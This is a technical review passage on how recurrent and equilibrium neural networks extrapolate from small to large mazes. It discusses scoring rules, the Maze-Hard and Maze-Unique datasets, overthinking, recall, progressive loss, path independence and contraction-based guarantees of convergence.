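The formula can also be reversed. Dividing −ln(accuracy) by the number of pixels gives the error rate that would produce a given score. A rate of about 1.8 wrong pixels per million fits both the 201 × 201 score of Bansal and colleagues and their best network's 97.3 per cent on 59 × 59 mazes. The 201 × 201 estimate is uncertain because only 100 mazes were tested, and the rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6 per million. Still, the two scores are no evidence that the network labelled pixels less reliably on the larger mazes.

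Real errors are not independent, because a network that follows a wrong branch mislabels a whole stretch of corridor, and even a single drawn cell covers four pixels. When errors cluster, fewer mazes contain one, so exact match is higher than the formula predicts from the same per-pixel rate. As a rough check on the 201 × 201 results, independent errors at the rate above would leave about 74 of 100 mazes with no errors, 22 with one wrong pixel and 4 with more. The actual counts were 74, 20 and 6, so clustering was slight. A network that took wrong turnings would produce many more mazes with long runs of errors.

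The pixels' positions also matter, because the black border never contains any of the route and so should be easy to label. The border makes up 44 per cent of the image of a 9 × 9 maze but only 9 per cent of the image of a 59 × 59 maze, so the number of pixels inside it grows 43-fold between these sizes, while the total grows 27-fold. The per-pixel error rate may also rise with maze size, which is what the experiment is meant to test. The formula gives the fall in exact-match accuracy to expect if only the number of pixels changes, and only a steeper fall suggests that the method works less well on larger mazes. Publishing per-pixel error rates next to the exact-match scores would make any such decline easy to see.

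A single wrong pixel is also a different kind of error from a wrong route. If a scorer gave each drawn cell the majority label of its four pixels, the 20 mazes with one wrong pixel would count as solved, and the score on 201 × 201 mazes would rise from 74 to at least 94 per cent.

### Maze-Hard tests long routes at one size

Many papers since 2025 report results on a different data set, Maze-Hard. Wang and colleagues released it with their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small recurrent network for puzzles. The data set has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, all 30 × 30 (counting every cell, open or blocked), with route lengths of at least 110. Huang and colleagues put the average route length at 113.79, so most routes are only slightly longer than the minimum.

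The test mazes are thus the same size as the training mazes and closely match them in route length. Solving them after only 1,000 examples is difficult, but the task is in-distribution, so even a perfect score would not show extrapolation to larger mazes. Many of the networks could not take a larger maze as input anyway. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* that recursive transformers, a type common in this work, accept only the input size used in training.

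The labels raise a separate problem, because the data set marks only one shortest route per maze, the one its A* program happened to find. These mazes have loops, and according to Salvatori and colleagues one maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short routes. The number doubles with each obstacle that a route can pass on either side over the same distance, so 14 such obstacles give 16,384 routes and 33 give more than eight billion.

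On a maze like that, a network that found a shortest route but broke ties at random would almost never match the label. Networks that score around 85 per cent by exact match must therefore have learned something of how the A* program breaks ties, as well as how to find short routes. Training encourages this because it penalises every shortest route except the labelled one. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) explicitly defines success as matching one canonical route and reports validity, optimality and F1 as extra diagnostics.

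Etcheverry and colleagues report scores for two separately trained neural cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that update by one learned rule and receive information only from their neighbours. One network learned from the original A* labels, and the other from breadth-first search (BFS) labels for the same mazes. Each network's score is the share of test mazes on which it reproduced the route given by the algorithm used to label its training data. The scores were 86.6 per cent "on A*" and 94.7 per cent "on BFS".

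The training differed in another way too. The second network also trained on rotated and reflected copies of the mazes, while the first did not, because turning a maze can change which of several shortest routes A* finds. The gap of eight percentage points therefore combines the effects of the labels and the extra training data. More than 98 per cent of the answers were valid in both cases, so most of the first network's "failures" were complete routes that differed from the label. Some would have been just as short and others longer. (In a separate comparison in the same paper, a network finished with the exact A* route on only 790 of the 1,000 test mazes. It is not clear why this is lower than 86.6 per cent.)

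Comparisons between papers can mix scoring rules. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, report that their network found a valid path in 98.56 per cent of Maze-Hard mazes and one of optimal length in 94.18 per cent. The same table lists 74.5 per cent for HRM and 85.3 per cent for its simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), under "Valid Optimal". But the HRM and TRM figures are exact-match scores, which give no credit for a shortest path that differs from the reference path. Their network may well be better, but the difference between these scores does not measure by how much.

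### Maze-Unique removes the ambiguity

Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique to give every maze a single correct answer. They generated perfect mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, sampled pairs of start and goal, kept those with routes in a target range of lengths, and removed duplicates between the 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes. The average route length is 119.75, slightly longer than in Maze-Hard. Salvatori and colleagues use routes of 100 to 140, check that each maze has only one solution, and set aside mazes for validation. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) uses both data sets, but uses Maze-Unique to study whether a network settles on one answer, because ambiguous labels can interfere with that.

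Scores on the two data sets are not comparable. TRM scores 85.3 per cent on Maze-Hard but 44.9 per cent on Maze-Unique in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. This gap does not show that unique solutions are harder to find, because they had deliberately shrunk the network from two layers to one and from 512 numbers per position to 128. Larger versions came close to a perfect score, which left no room to compare methods. They also reported the score of the best version of each model seen during training. They describe no separate validation set, so the test mazes probably influenced the choice. Salvatori and colleagues reached 99.9 per cent on Maze-Unique with a different kind of network that has only 32,000 weights.

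Maze-Unique makes exact match a fair scoring rule, but like Maze-Hard, it does not test extrapolation, because its training and test mazes are the same size.

### What to check in a reported maze result

- Whether the test mazes differ from the training mazes in size, route length or generator, and how the source counts size.
- The score on new mazes of the training size.
- Whether the large mazes influenced the design, the saved version of the network or the number of iterations.
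- What the control has in common with the main network: depth, reach, number of weights or computation at test time.
- The number of training runs and test mazes, and whether the averages leave out failed runs.
- How the experimenters chose the final answer, and whether that choice needed the solutions.
- Whether every score in a comparison uses the same scoring rule and, if the mazes have loops, the same labels.
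- Whether exact-match accuracy falls faster than the growing number of pixels would predict.

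## Running longer: extra iterations and overthinking

In the first maze experiments that ran a recurrent network for more iterations at test time than in training, a few extra helped a great deal. Later experiments with the same design showed that too many could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Five more iterations

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* first compares recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal effective depth, all trained on 9 × 9 mazes, without giving the recurrent ones extra iterations. The table shows their average exact-match accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes.

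| Effective depth (layers) | Iterations of the recurrent network | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 24 | 5 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 28 | 6 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 8 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 10 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The recurrent networks did better at every depth, though by only seven percentage points at 44 layers. Accuracy was low because the test mazes differed in size from the training mazes; both kinds of network do well when the sizes match. Because accuracy rose with depth, Schwarzschild and colleagues then trained recurrent networks with 20 iterations, an effective depth of 84 layers. These solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes in 20 iterations, and more than 70 per cent when run for five more.

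The five extra iterations must have helped by further processing information that was already within the network's reach. A 13 × 13 maze is 25 pixels across, and a network with 84 layers reaches 84 pixels in every direction, so every wall could affect every output pixel before the extra iterations began. On new 9 × 9 mazes, extra iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point.

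Prefix sums gave a similar result and showed more clearly what the iterations do. Networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 25 to 35 per cent of 40-digit strings with 9 to 11 iterations, and with extra iterations they could solve more than 90 per cent of longer strings. When Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted the output after each iteration, the digits settled from first to last. A procedure that works along the string needs more iterations for a longer string, so a fixed number would leave the end of a long string unfinished.

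### What dilated filters rule out

Recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal depth have equal reach, so limited reach could explain why both did badly but not why the recurrent ones did better. Dilated filters can test this explanation. Even the smallest dilation doubles the reach of each layer, so 20 layers reach at least 40 pixels, well over the 25 needed.

| Effective depth | Recurrent, ordinary filters | Recurrent, dilated | Feed-forward, ordinary filters | Feed-forward, dilated |
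|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 14.7% | 24.2% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 50.5% | 17.7% | 26.5% |

Dilation helped both kinds of network, so short reach was part of the problem. But it cannot be the only reason feed-forward networks fail on larger mazes, because every dilated feed-forward network could span the maze and none solved more than 27 per cent of the test set. At 36 layers, dilation also widened the recurrent network's lead from 5 percentage points to 24, though the size of that lead is uncertain because the recurrent network's score of 50.5 per cent has a standard deviation of 8 points. The test does not show why repeating one block works better.

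### Networks with a learned stopping rule

In the Maryland experiments, a person chose how many iterations to run. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, made the stopping point part of what the network learns. Their method adapts Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, from 2016. At each step t, an extra layer reads the network's current state, the array of numbers that the block passes to itself, and computes a halting score pₜ between 0 and 1. The run ends at the first step where

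p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε a small constant. The answer comes from an average of all the states up to that step, weighted by their halting scores. Training rewards correct answers and also, to a lesser degree, a total that builds up quickly, which discourages unnecessary steps.

The training set mixed 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9 with 50,000 of size 15 × 15. The test mazes were 19 × 19 and 25 × 25, and the researchers used neither size to tune the networks. They compared several designs with equal numbers of weights. ConvGRU and hConvGRU are older recurrent networks with gates, which control how much of the old state is kept at each step. LocRNN is the researchers' own gated design, based on a model of the primate visual cortex.

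| Network | When it stops | Training sizes | 19 × 19 | 25 × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN | Learned rule | 98.4% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU | Learned rule | 98.4% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hConvGRU | When its state has almost stopped changing | 99.5% | 50.3% | 21.4% |
| hConvGRU | After the number of steps used in training | 99.7% | 16.2% | 5.3% |

The two hConvGRU rows show that letting the network run past its training limit tripled its score on 19 × 19 mazes and quadrupled it on 25 × 25 mazes. Networks with a learned stopping rule also ran longer on mazes with longer routes, including routes longer than any they had trained on, so the rule adjusted to each maze and not just to the size of the image.

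Accuracy still fell quickly with maze size. LocRNN scored 86.8 per cent on 19 × 19 mazes but only 50 per cent on 25 × 25 mazes. The larger images have more pixels (3,136 rather than 1,936), but at a constant error rate per pixel the score would have dropped only to about 80 per cent, so the method itself worked less well on the larger mazes.

A feed-forward network and a recurrent network without gates solved no mazes at either the training sizes or larger ones, so their failures are not evidence about extrapolation. Veerabadran and colleagues took the recurrent network's failure as a sign that specialised operations such as gating are important. But the Maryland networks have no gates and learn 9 × 9 mazes easily, so gating can't be necessary for mazes in general.

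### Overthinking

A good stopping rule matters most when extra iterations make the answer worse. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* gives an early example from a network trained with six iterations. After four iterations on one maze, the output showed two routes leaving the start. The wrong route then faded, and every pixel was correct at the seventh and eighth iterations, but a few were wrong at the ninth. Schwarzschild and colleagues remarked that people who have solved a maze do not suddenly get it wrong when they have more time, and asked whether one could build networks whose accuracy only rises with more computation.

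Bansal and colleagues studied this loss of a correct answer, which they call overthinking, a year later. They trained the 2021 design with 30 iterations and ran it for much longer on 13 × 13 mazes. Its accuracy peaked at 85.6 per cent after about 40 iterations and then fell steeply. (The peak is higher than the 70 per cent of 2021, but the networks were larger and the maze data had changed.)

Overthinking also occurs on problems no harder than the training set. Networks trained on 32-digit prefix sums solved 24-digit strings in fewer iterations than they used in training, then lost correct answers as they kept running. In chess, where the board size is fixed, accuracy dropped substantially after about 70 iterations. The damage comes from the number of iterations, and larger mazes are more prone to it because they need more iterations to solve.

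This is unsurprising, because the usual training method scores the answer after a fixed number of iterations and never penalises what happens to the state afterwards. Suppose that each iteration enlarges a small distortion in the state by 5 per cent. After 30 iterations the distortion is about four times its original size, and the final layers may well still produce the right answer. After 200 iterations it is about 17,000 times its original size. Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state changed from one iteration to the next, and found that the change grew explosively in the networks that overthink.

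### Recall

The first remedy is recall, which supplies the maze again at every iteration. In the 2021 design, the first layer p turns the maze image x into a starting state, the block r updates the state m times, and the last layers h turn the final state into an answer:

φ₀ = p(x),  φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁),  answer = h(φₘ).

The maze x appears only in the first step. From then on, the state φ is the network's only record of where the walls are, and if an iteration damages that record, no later iteration can restore it. Recall changes the middle step to

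φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x]),

where the brackets mean that the network stacks the maze image on top of the state. The state has 128 numbers at each pixel and the image has three, for red, green and blue. An extra layer at the start of the block reduces the 131 numbers to 128 again, so the rest of the block is unchanged.

Pang and Werbos had already used this idea in the 1990s, supplying the maze afresh at each iteration. The extra layer increases the number of weights in the basic network by about 151,000, or 24 per cent. Bansal and colleagues argue that this added capacity does not explain why recall works, because making networks without recall deeper or wider had helped far less.

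### Progressive loss

The second remedy changes the training. A network that always runs for exactly 30 iterations can learn behaviour tied to particular iterations, such as an operation that only works on the fifth, and such behaviour is useless at iteration 500. Progressive loss trains the network to improve whatever state it starts from. For each batch of mazes, with a maximum of m iterations (30 here), training goes through these steps:

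1. Choose n at random from 0 to m − 1, then choose k at random from 1 to m − n.
2. Run the network for n iterations without recording how the weights affect the result. This produces a partly finished state.
3. Run it for k more iterations from that state, this time keeping the record, and measure the error of the answer. This error is L(progressive).
4. Start again from the maze, run all m iterations, and measure the error of that answer. This error is L(full).
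5. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two errors:

L = (1 − α) × L(full) + α × L(progressive).

For example, if n is 12 and k is 9, the network receives the state from its own twelfth iteration, as though the run were just beginning, and has nine iterations to improve it. This part of the training adjusts the network using only those nine iterations. Because the starting state may contain mistakes, the network is also trained to correct them. The error is the average of −log q over all pixels, where q is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct label.

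The weight α sets how much the partly finished runs count. Bansal and colleagues tried five values for mazes and got the best results with 0.01, which leaves 99 per cent of the weight on the ordinary full run. For prefix sums the best value was 1, which gives the full run no weight. Replacing the random starting point with n = 0, so that every run began from the input itself, lowered average accuracy on 512-digit prefix sums from 97.1 to 90.3 per cent.

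Varying the number of iterations in training also prevents overthinking in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests such transformers on problems that require several reasoning steps. With one exception, the models trained with a fixed number of iterations showed signs of overthinking when they ran for up to 40 iterations. A model trained with varying numbers of iterations showed no such signs in any training run.

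### From 13 × 13 to 801 × 801

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with recall, progressive loss, both or neither to separate the effects of the two. The table shows each version's average peak accuracy after training on 9 × 9 mazes, with the iteration at which it peaked in brackets.

| Network | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 85.6% (40) | 0% |
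| Progressive loss only | 86.1% (38) | 0% |
| Recall only | 99.9% (94) | 82.7% (999) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 99.9% (70) | 97.3% (984) |

Recall is clearly necessary, because without it the networks solved no 59 × 59 mazes at any iteration. Even a perfect stopping rule would not have helped. This isn't strictly overthinking, since the networks never reached a correct answer to lose. The decay that follows the correct answer on 13 × 13 mazes probably sets in before the network can finish a 59 × 59 maze.

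The case for progressive loss is weaker. It made no difference on 13 × 13 mazes, and its 15-point gain on 59 × 59 mazes is about as large as the spread between training runs without it. That spread fell to less than one point with progressive loss, so its main benefit may be to make bad training runs rarer rather than to improve good ones. On 512-digit prefix sums, adding progressive loss to recall raised accuracy only from 96.2 to 97.1 per cent, but roughly halved the number of iterations needed, from 466 to 237. In chess, only the networks with both recall and progressive loss stayed accurate when run for many iterations.

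Networks with both remedies also produced the 74 per cent score on 201 × 201 mazes and solved the 801 × 801 maze, the largest in the paper. That maze took 20,000 iterations, more than 650 times as many as in training. (One caption gives 10,000 iterations, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers matches only 20,000.) This was a single example, so it doesn't show how often the networks succeed at that size.

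Knutson and colleagues later tested one of these networks independently, on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. With 3,000 iterations it solved all of them, and running longer never reduced its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' earlier results suggest an error rate of about 1.8 wrong pixels per million, at which the network should have made a mistake on roughly seven of the hundred 99 × 99 mazes. Knutson and colleagues had chosen the best-performing kind of network and ran it for three times as long as in the 59 × 59 test, and either could explain the difference. Newer networks have since beaten the 2022 results. For example, the neural cellular automata of Etcheverry and colleagues solved every test maze at both 59 × 59 and 201 × 201.

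### A penalty on running time

At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues also tried a training objective that penalised running time by giving more weight to errors at later iterations. The resulting networks solved more than 99 per cent of their training mazes and 93.8 per cent of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes. On 512-digit prefix sums they averaged 72.5 per cent, about 25 points below progressive loss.

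The larger image cannot explain this collapse. A 59 × 59 maze has about three times as many pixels as a 33 × 33 one, so at a constant error rate per pixel, accuracy would have fallen from 93.8 to about 83 per cent. The procedure stopped working altogether somewhere between the two sizes. Bansal and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and don't explain the failure.

If testing had stopped at 33 × 33, we would have seen the network solve mazes more than three times as wide as its training mazes, with no sign of a limit. Veerabadran and colleagues tested mazes only up to 25 × 25, and their training objective also favoured short runs, though by a different formula. We therefore cannot tell from their results how the learned stopping rule would perform on much larger mazes.

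### How reliable the remedies are

The published averages come from wide networks and leave out training runs that failed. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained narrower networks with both remedies and found them unreliable. On prefix sums, their networks used 32 numbers per position, compared with 400 in Bansal and colleagues' networks. Only two of 30 training runs produced a network that solved more than 90 per cent of 512-digit strings.

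They traced the trouble to growth in the state. For each layer in the block, they computed the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and this factor was usually above 1. The state can then grow at every iteration until its numbers are too large for the computer to store. Some networks were stable for the few iterations used in training and became unstable only when a larger problem required more. Recall does not prevent this, because it restores the maze but does not limit the size of the state.

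Bear and colleagues' own version limits the stretching, so that each iteration brings any two states closer together. With this constraint, 28 of 30 runs passed 90 per cent on the same strings. However, many of the constrained networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes learned trivial solutions that did not carry over to larger ones. The team therefore trained on 17 × 17 mazes and tested on 33 × 33, a much smaller increase in size than from 9 × 9 to 59 × 59.

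### Interfering with a running network

If recall works by letting the network repair its state, a network with recall should recover from deliberate damage. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13 × 13 mazes. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, or replaced the state with zeros. They also ran the network on maze B for 50 iterations, then put the resulting state into a run on maze A. The table shows the average number of iterations to a solution, with peak accuracy in brackets. In the last test, the count must start when the state is swapped, since every average is below 50.

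| Interference | Recall only | Recall and progressive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 (100%) | 22.1 (100%) |
| Noise added to the state | 35.7 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) |
| State replaced with zeros | 35.0 (96%) | 22.5 (100%) |
| State taken from another maze | 33.9 (97%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Both kinds of network recovered in nearly every case. Progressive loss made recovery faster, as expected, because it trains networks from partly finished states. In networks with both remedies, replacing the state with zeros added less than half an iteration on average. The network can therefore do almost without the first layer's starting state, because it can rebuild what it needs from the copy of the maze it receives at each iteration. In a separate test, the researchers erased the state after 50 iterations, when the maze was already solved, and the network solved it again.

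The swap was harder to recover from. A network with both remedies took about 29 iterations to solve maze A when it started from the finished state for maze B, compared with 22 from a normal start, presumably because it had to remove the old route as well as find the new one.

Networks without recall scored zero in all three tests, but two of these zeros were inevitable. Bear and colleagues point out that the layers in these networks have no bias terms, constants added to a layer's output. Without them, a layer turns zeros into zeros, so a network without recall can never recover from an empty state. After a swap, such a network has no information about maze A and could at best keep showing the answer to maze B. Only the noise test could have turned out differently, but a single disturbance after the first iteration prevented the networks from solving any maze.

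Bansal and colleagues also changed the problem during a run. After 50 iterations they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, and the networks with recall corrected their answers within a few iterations. This is an easy test, since the new route is the old one with its end cut off. The corresponding test on prefix sums is more informative. Flipping one input digit reverses every output digit from that position onwards, so an earlier flip requires more corrections. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped digit moved towards the end of the string, which suggests that the correction travels along the string at a constant speed.

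These tests used a few representative networks and problems only slightly larger than those in training. Within that range, the final answer depended on the input maze and hardly at all on the network's starting state. The state also changed less with each iteration, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that it settles to a fixed point, though later measurements only partly support this.

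## Convergence and path independence

The damage tests of Bansal and colleagues suggested that a network with recall, which receives the maze again at every iteration, reaches the same answer from almost any starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, made this property the centre of an explanation. Their hypothesis is that a network can use extra iterations well if it ends in the same behaviour whatever state it starts from. They call this path independence. (The path is the network's sequence of internal states and has nothing to do with the route through the maze.)

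### Fixed points, cycles and path independence

Anil and colleagues illustrate the idea with two simple rules. The first adds 1 to a number at every iteration:

x → x + 1.

Ten iterations take 0 to 10 and 5 to 15, so the result depends on both the starting number and the number of iterations. The second rule moves the number halfway to 1:

x → (x + 1)/2.

Starting from 0, the second rule gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 1, and extra iterations only bring them closer. This rule is path independent, unlike the first.

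The number 1 is a fixed point of the second rule, because applying the rule to 1 gives 1. Other rules end in a limit cycle, a sequence of states that repeats for ever. For example, x → 3.2x(1 − x) settles into alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799 from almost any starting number between 0 and 1. Path independence, as Anil and colleagues define it, allows such cycles and requires only that every starting state leads to the same long-run behaviour.

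They compare the two kinds of rule to two familiar computations. A program that repeatedly steps downhill in a bowl-shaped landscape reaches the bottom from any starting point, though it takes more steps if the bowl has an awkward shape. The result of a weather simulation depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day. If a maze network works like the downhill program, it needs only more iterations to solve a larger maze.

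Path independence is useful only in a network with recall. Without recall, the starting state is the network's only source of information about the maze, so a network that forgot its starting state would treat every maze alike. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* makes this argument more precise. For almost all settings of the weights, a network without recall has only isolated fixed points, which are the same for every input, and the input can only select one of them. The set of fixed points also changes with the size of the problem, so what the network learned about selecting them at one size may be useless at another. In the paper's experiments, networks without recall solved no prefix sums, the only one of the three tasks tested in which the test problems were larger than the training problems.

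### Equilibrium models

Anil and colleagues worked with equilibrium models, which search for a fixed point directly. If x is the maze and f is the repeated block, the model looks for a state z* such that

z* = f(x, z*).

The last layers then turn z* into an answer. The simplest way to find z* is to apply the block repeatedly until the state almost stops changing. A solver such as Broyden's method can be faster, because it uses the changes at earlier steps to make a better next guess. The residual, ‖f(x, z) − z‖, is how much applying the block once more would change the state, and it is zero at a fixed point.

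Ordinary training traces the error back through every iteration and has to store them all. An equilibrium model can instead use implicit differentiation, which works out how a small change in the weights w would move the fixed point:

dz*/dw = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w.

For example, the rule x → (x + w)/2 has the fixed point w. Both derivatives on the right-hand side of the formula are 1/2, so it gives (1 − 1/2)⁻¹ × 1/2 = 1, which is correct because the fixed point moves exactly as far as w does. The formula uses only the fixed point, not the steps that led to it. Phantom gradients, an approximation that needs less computation, avoid inverting the large matrix. Neither method guarantees that the trained model has a single fixed point, or even any.

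### The Asymptotic Alignment score

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues introduced the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two mazes, A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the network on each maze from a state of zeros. Call the final states a and b.
2. Run it on maze A again, this time starting from b, and on maze B starting from a. Call the new final states a′ and b′.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of a and a′, which is (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖), and do the same for b and b′.
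4. Average the two results.

A score of 1 means the final states point in the same direction as before, so the other maze's state has had no lasting effect. A lower score means the final state still depends on the starting state. In the maze experiments, each maze had ten different starting states. Bansal and colleagues had also swapped states between mazes, but they checked the network's answer, while this score compares the hidden states.

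The score cannot distinguish a fixed point from a small cycle. In the limit cycles that Anil and colleagues found on mazes, the states differed by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of their length. Two vectors that differ by 1.5 per cent have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, so the score would still round to 1.

### Maze results

Anil and colleagues tested whether the score could be trusted by using an optimiser to search for starting states that made the final state as different as possible from the usual one. They set no limit on how much the optimiser could change the starting state. The table shows the results for two networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes and tested on 500 mazes of size 13 × 13.

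| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Both networks have recall, so recall does not guarantee path independence. The path-dependent network trained with 8 iterations and ran for 12 in the test, while the path-independent one trained with 32 and ran for 500, so the first had much less time to recover from a bad start. More time might not have helped it, though, because its accuracy peaked at 12 iterations and was lower in longer runs.

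On 25 × 25 mazes, an equilibrium model trained with implicit differentiation scored 100 per cent and one trained with phantom gradients scored 99.88 per cent. Both had alignment scores of 0.99. The 99.88 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because an exact-match score from one run on 500 mazes must be a multiple of 0.2 per cent. It could be an average over several runs, or the share of correct pixels, which would mean almost four wrong pixels per maze.

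The phantom-gradient model did not need to converge during training. On 9 × 9 mazes, with 40 solver steps, its accuracy was 99.96 per cent even though its residual was 11.83, compared with 1.4 for the other model. On 25 × 25 mazes, with 400 steps, its residual fell to 0.016.

Anil and colleagues also trained maze networks with different depths, solvers and training methods, and found that accuracy on larger mazes rose with the alignment score. This correlation does not establish a cause, because a third factor, such as training with more iterations, could improve both.

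### Interventions on prefix sums

To look for a causal effect, Anil and colleagues ran controlled comparisons that changed path independence directly, but only on prefix sums. They retrained 12 networks in three ways and left everything else as it was:

- Half of the training examples started from random noise and the other half from zeros.
- The number of iterations varied at random, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the rest.
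- A penalty discouraged runs on the same problem from ending in similar states when they had different random starts.

The first two changes raised both the alignment score and accuracy, on strings of the training length and on longer ones. The penalty lowered both. Some networks trained with only six iterations did badly when they ran for six, but solved every string of the training length when they ran for more.

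This is better evidence than a correlation, though each change could also affect accuracy in other ways. Varying the number of iterations stops a network from relying on a particular iteration, much as progressive loss does. The penalty competes with the main training objective. Anil and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons on mazes.

### Guaranteeing a single fixed point

Bear and colleagues made path independence part of the network's design. They limited the repeated block so that, for any maze x and any two states v and w,

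‖f(x, v) − f(x, w)‖ ≤ K‖v − w‖, with K < 1.

A block with this property is a contraction. After m iterations, two runs on the same maze are at most Kᵐ times as far apart as they were at the start. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that each maze has exactly one fixed point and that every run approaches it. For example, the rule x → (x + 1)/2 is a contraction with K = 1/2.

To meet the condition, Bear and colleagues divide each layer's weights by slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. They also change the shortcut connections, which normally add a group of layers' input v to its output B(v) and could raise K to almost 2. Their shortcuts instead take a weighted average, (1 − γ)v + γB(v), with γ between 0 and 1. The layer that brings in the maze needs no limit, because its contribution is the same in both runs and cancels in the difference between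 their states.

Any K below 1 guarantees convergence, but Bear and colleagues wanted a value just below 1. Each iteration moves information a short distance, so the network has to preserve it for many iterations before it reaches the far side of the maze. In the Maryland design, information takes at least 29 iterations to cross a 59 × 59 maze and 400 to cross an 801 × 801 maze. The table shows what fraction of a difference between two states can remain after that many iterations.

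| K | Iterations that guarantee a 1,000-fold reduction | Largest share left after 29 iterations | Largest share left after 400 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 66 | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.99 | 688 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 97% | 67% |

A small K makes the network settle quickly, before distant walls can have much effect on the answer. A K close to 1 preserves their effect, but the network may take thousands of iterations to settle. For any fixed K, the effect of the most distant walls shrinks as the maze grows. A contraction that works on small mazes could therefore fail on very large ones, unless the last layers can detect very faint signals.

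The maze test, from 17 × 17 to 33 × 33, did not go far enough to show this. Bear and colleagues compared 14 constrained networks with 14 unconstrained ones and present the results as accuracy curves. They conclude, for their tasks as a whole, that much smaller networks perform similarly to earlier networks and often better. They report needing a thousand times fewer weights in some cases, but the reduction is smaller for mazes. Judging by the layer sizes, their maze networks have about 50,000 weights, one-sixteenth of the 780,000 in Bansal and colleagues' network.

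A more recent paper, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), proves the same guarantee using recall. Each iteration blends the input with the current state. If the input has enough weight, the network has a single fixed point that attracts every starting state. The weight required depends on the network and the problem.

### A network that cycles and still solves every maze

Knutson and colleagues examined the hidden states of two existing networks, each with 780,000 weights and trained on 9 × 9 mazes. DT-Recall, the solver from Bansal and colleagues, uses recall and was trained with progressive loss. PI-Net, the best equilibrium solver from Anil and colleagues, was trained with random starting states and random numbers of iterations.

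Each network ran for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size. The last 400 states were classified with topological data analysis, which places a small ball around each state and examines the shape that the balls form together. A fixed point gives one piece without a hole. A two-point cycle, in which the network alternates between two states, gives two pieces without holes. Alternating between two loops of states gives two pieces, each with a hole. The table shows the number of mazes with each outcome for DT-Recall.

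| Long-run behaviour | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two-loop cycle | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze but was less accurate than DT-Recall. DT-Recall solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 with 3,000 iterations, while PI-Net's accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Running PI-Net for longer would not have helped, since its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000. It converged on all the 69 × 69 mazes, so it must have converged to a wrong answer on some of them.

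The solver, Broyden's method, may partly explain PI-Net's failures. It has a setting that limits how much it stores from earlier steps. When Knutson and colleagues set this to 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Raising it to 1,000 improved accuracy but required much more memory, and an even higher value might have helped on the largest mazes. Broyden's method can also stop at an unstable fixed point, which repeatedly applying the block would move away from.

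DT-Recall can keep changing its state without changing the route it outputs, because its last layers reduce 128 numbers at each pixel to a single label. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports that the released network solved all 32 of the 9 × 9 mazes tested at every iteration from 25 to 120. On average, a pixel's label changed for the last time after 6.2 iterations on these mazes and 19.7 on 33 × 33 mazes.

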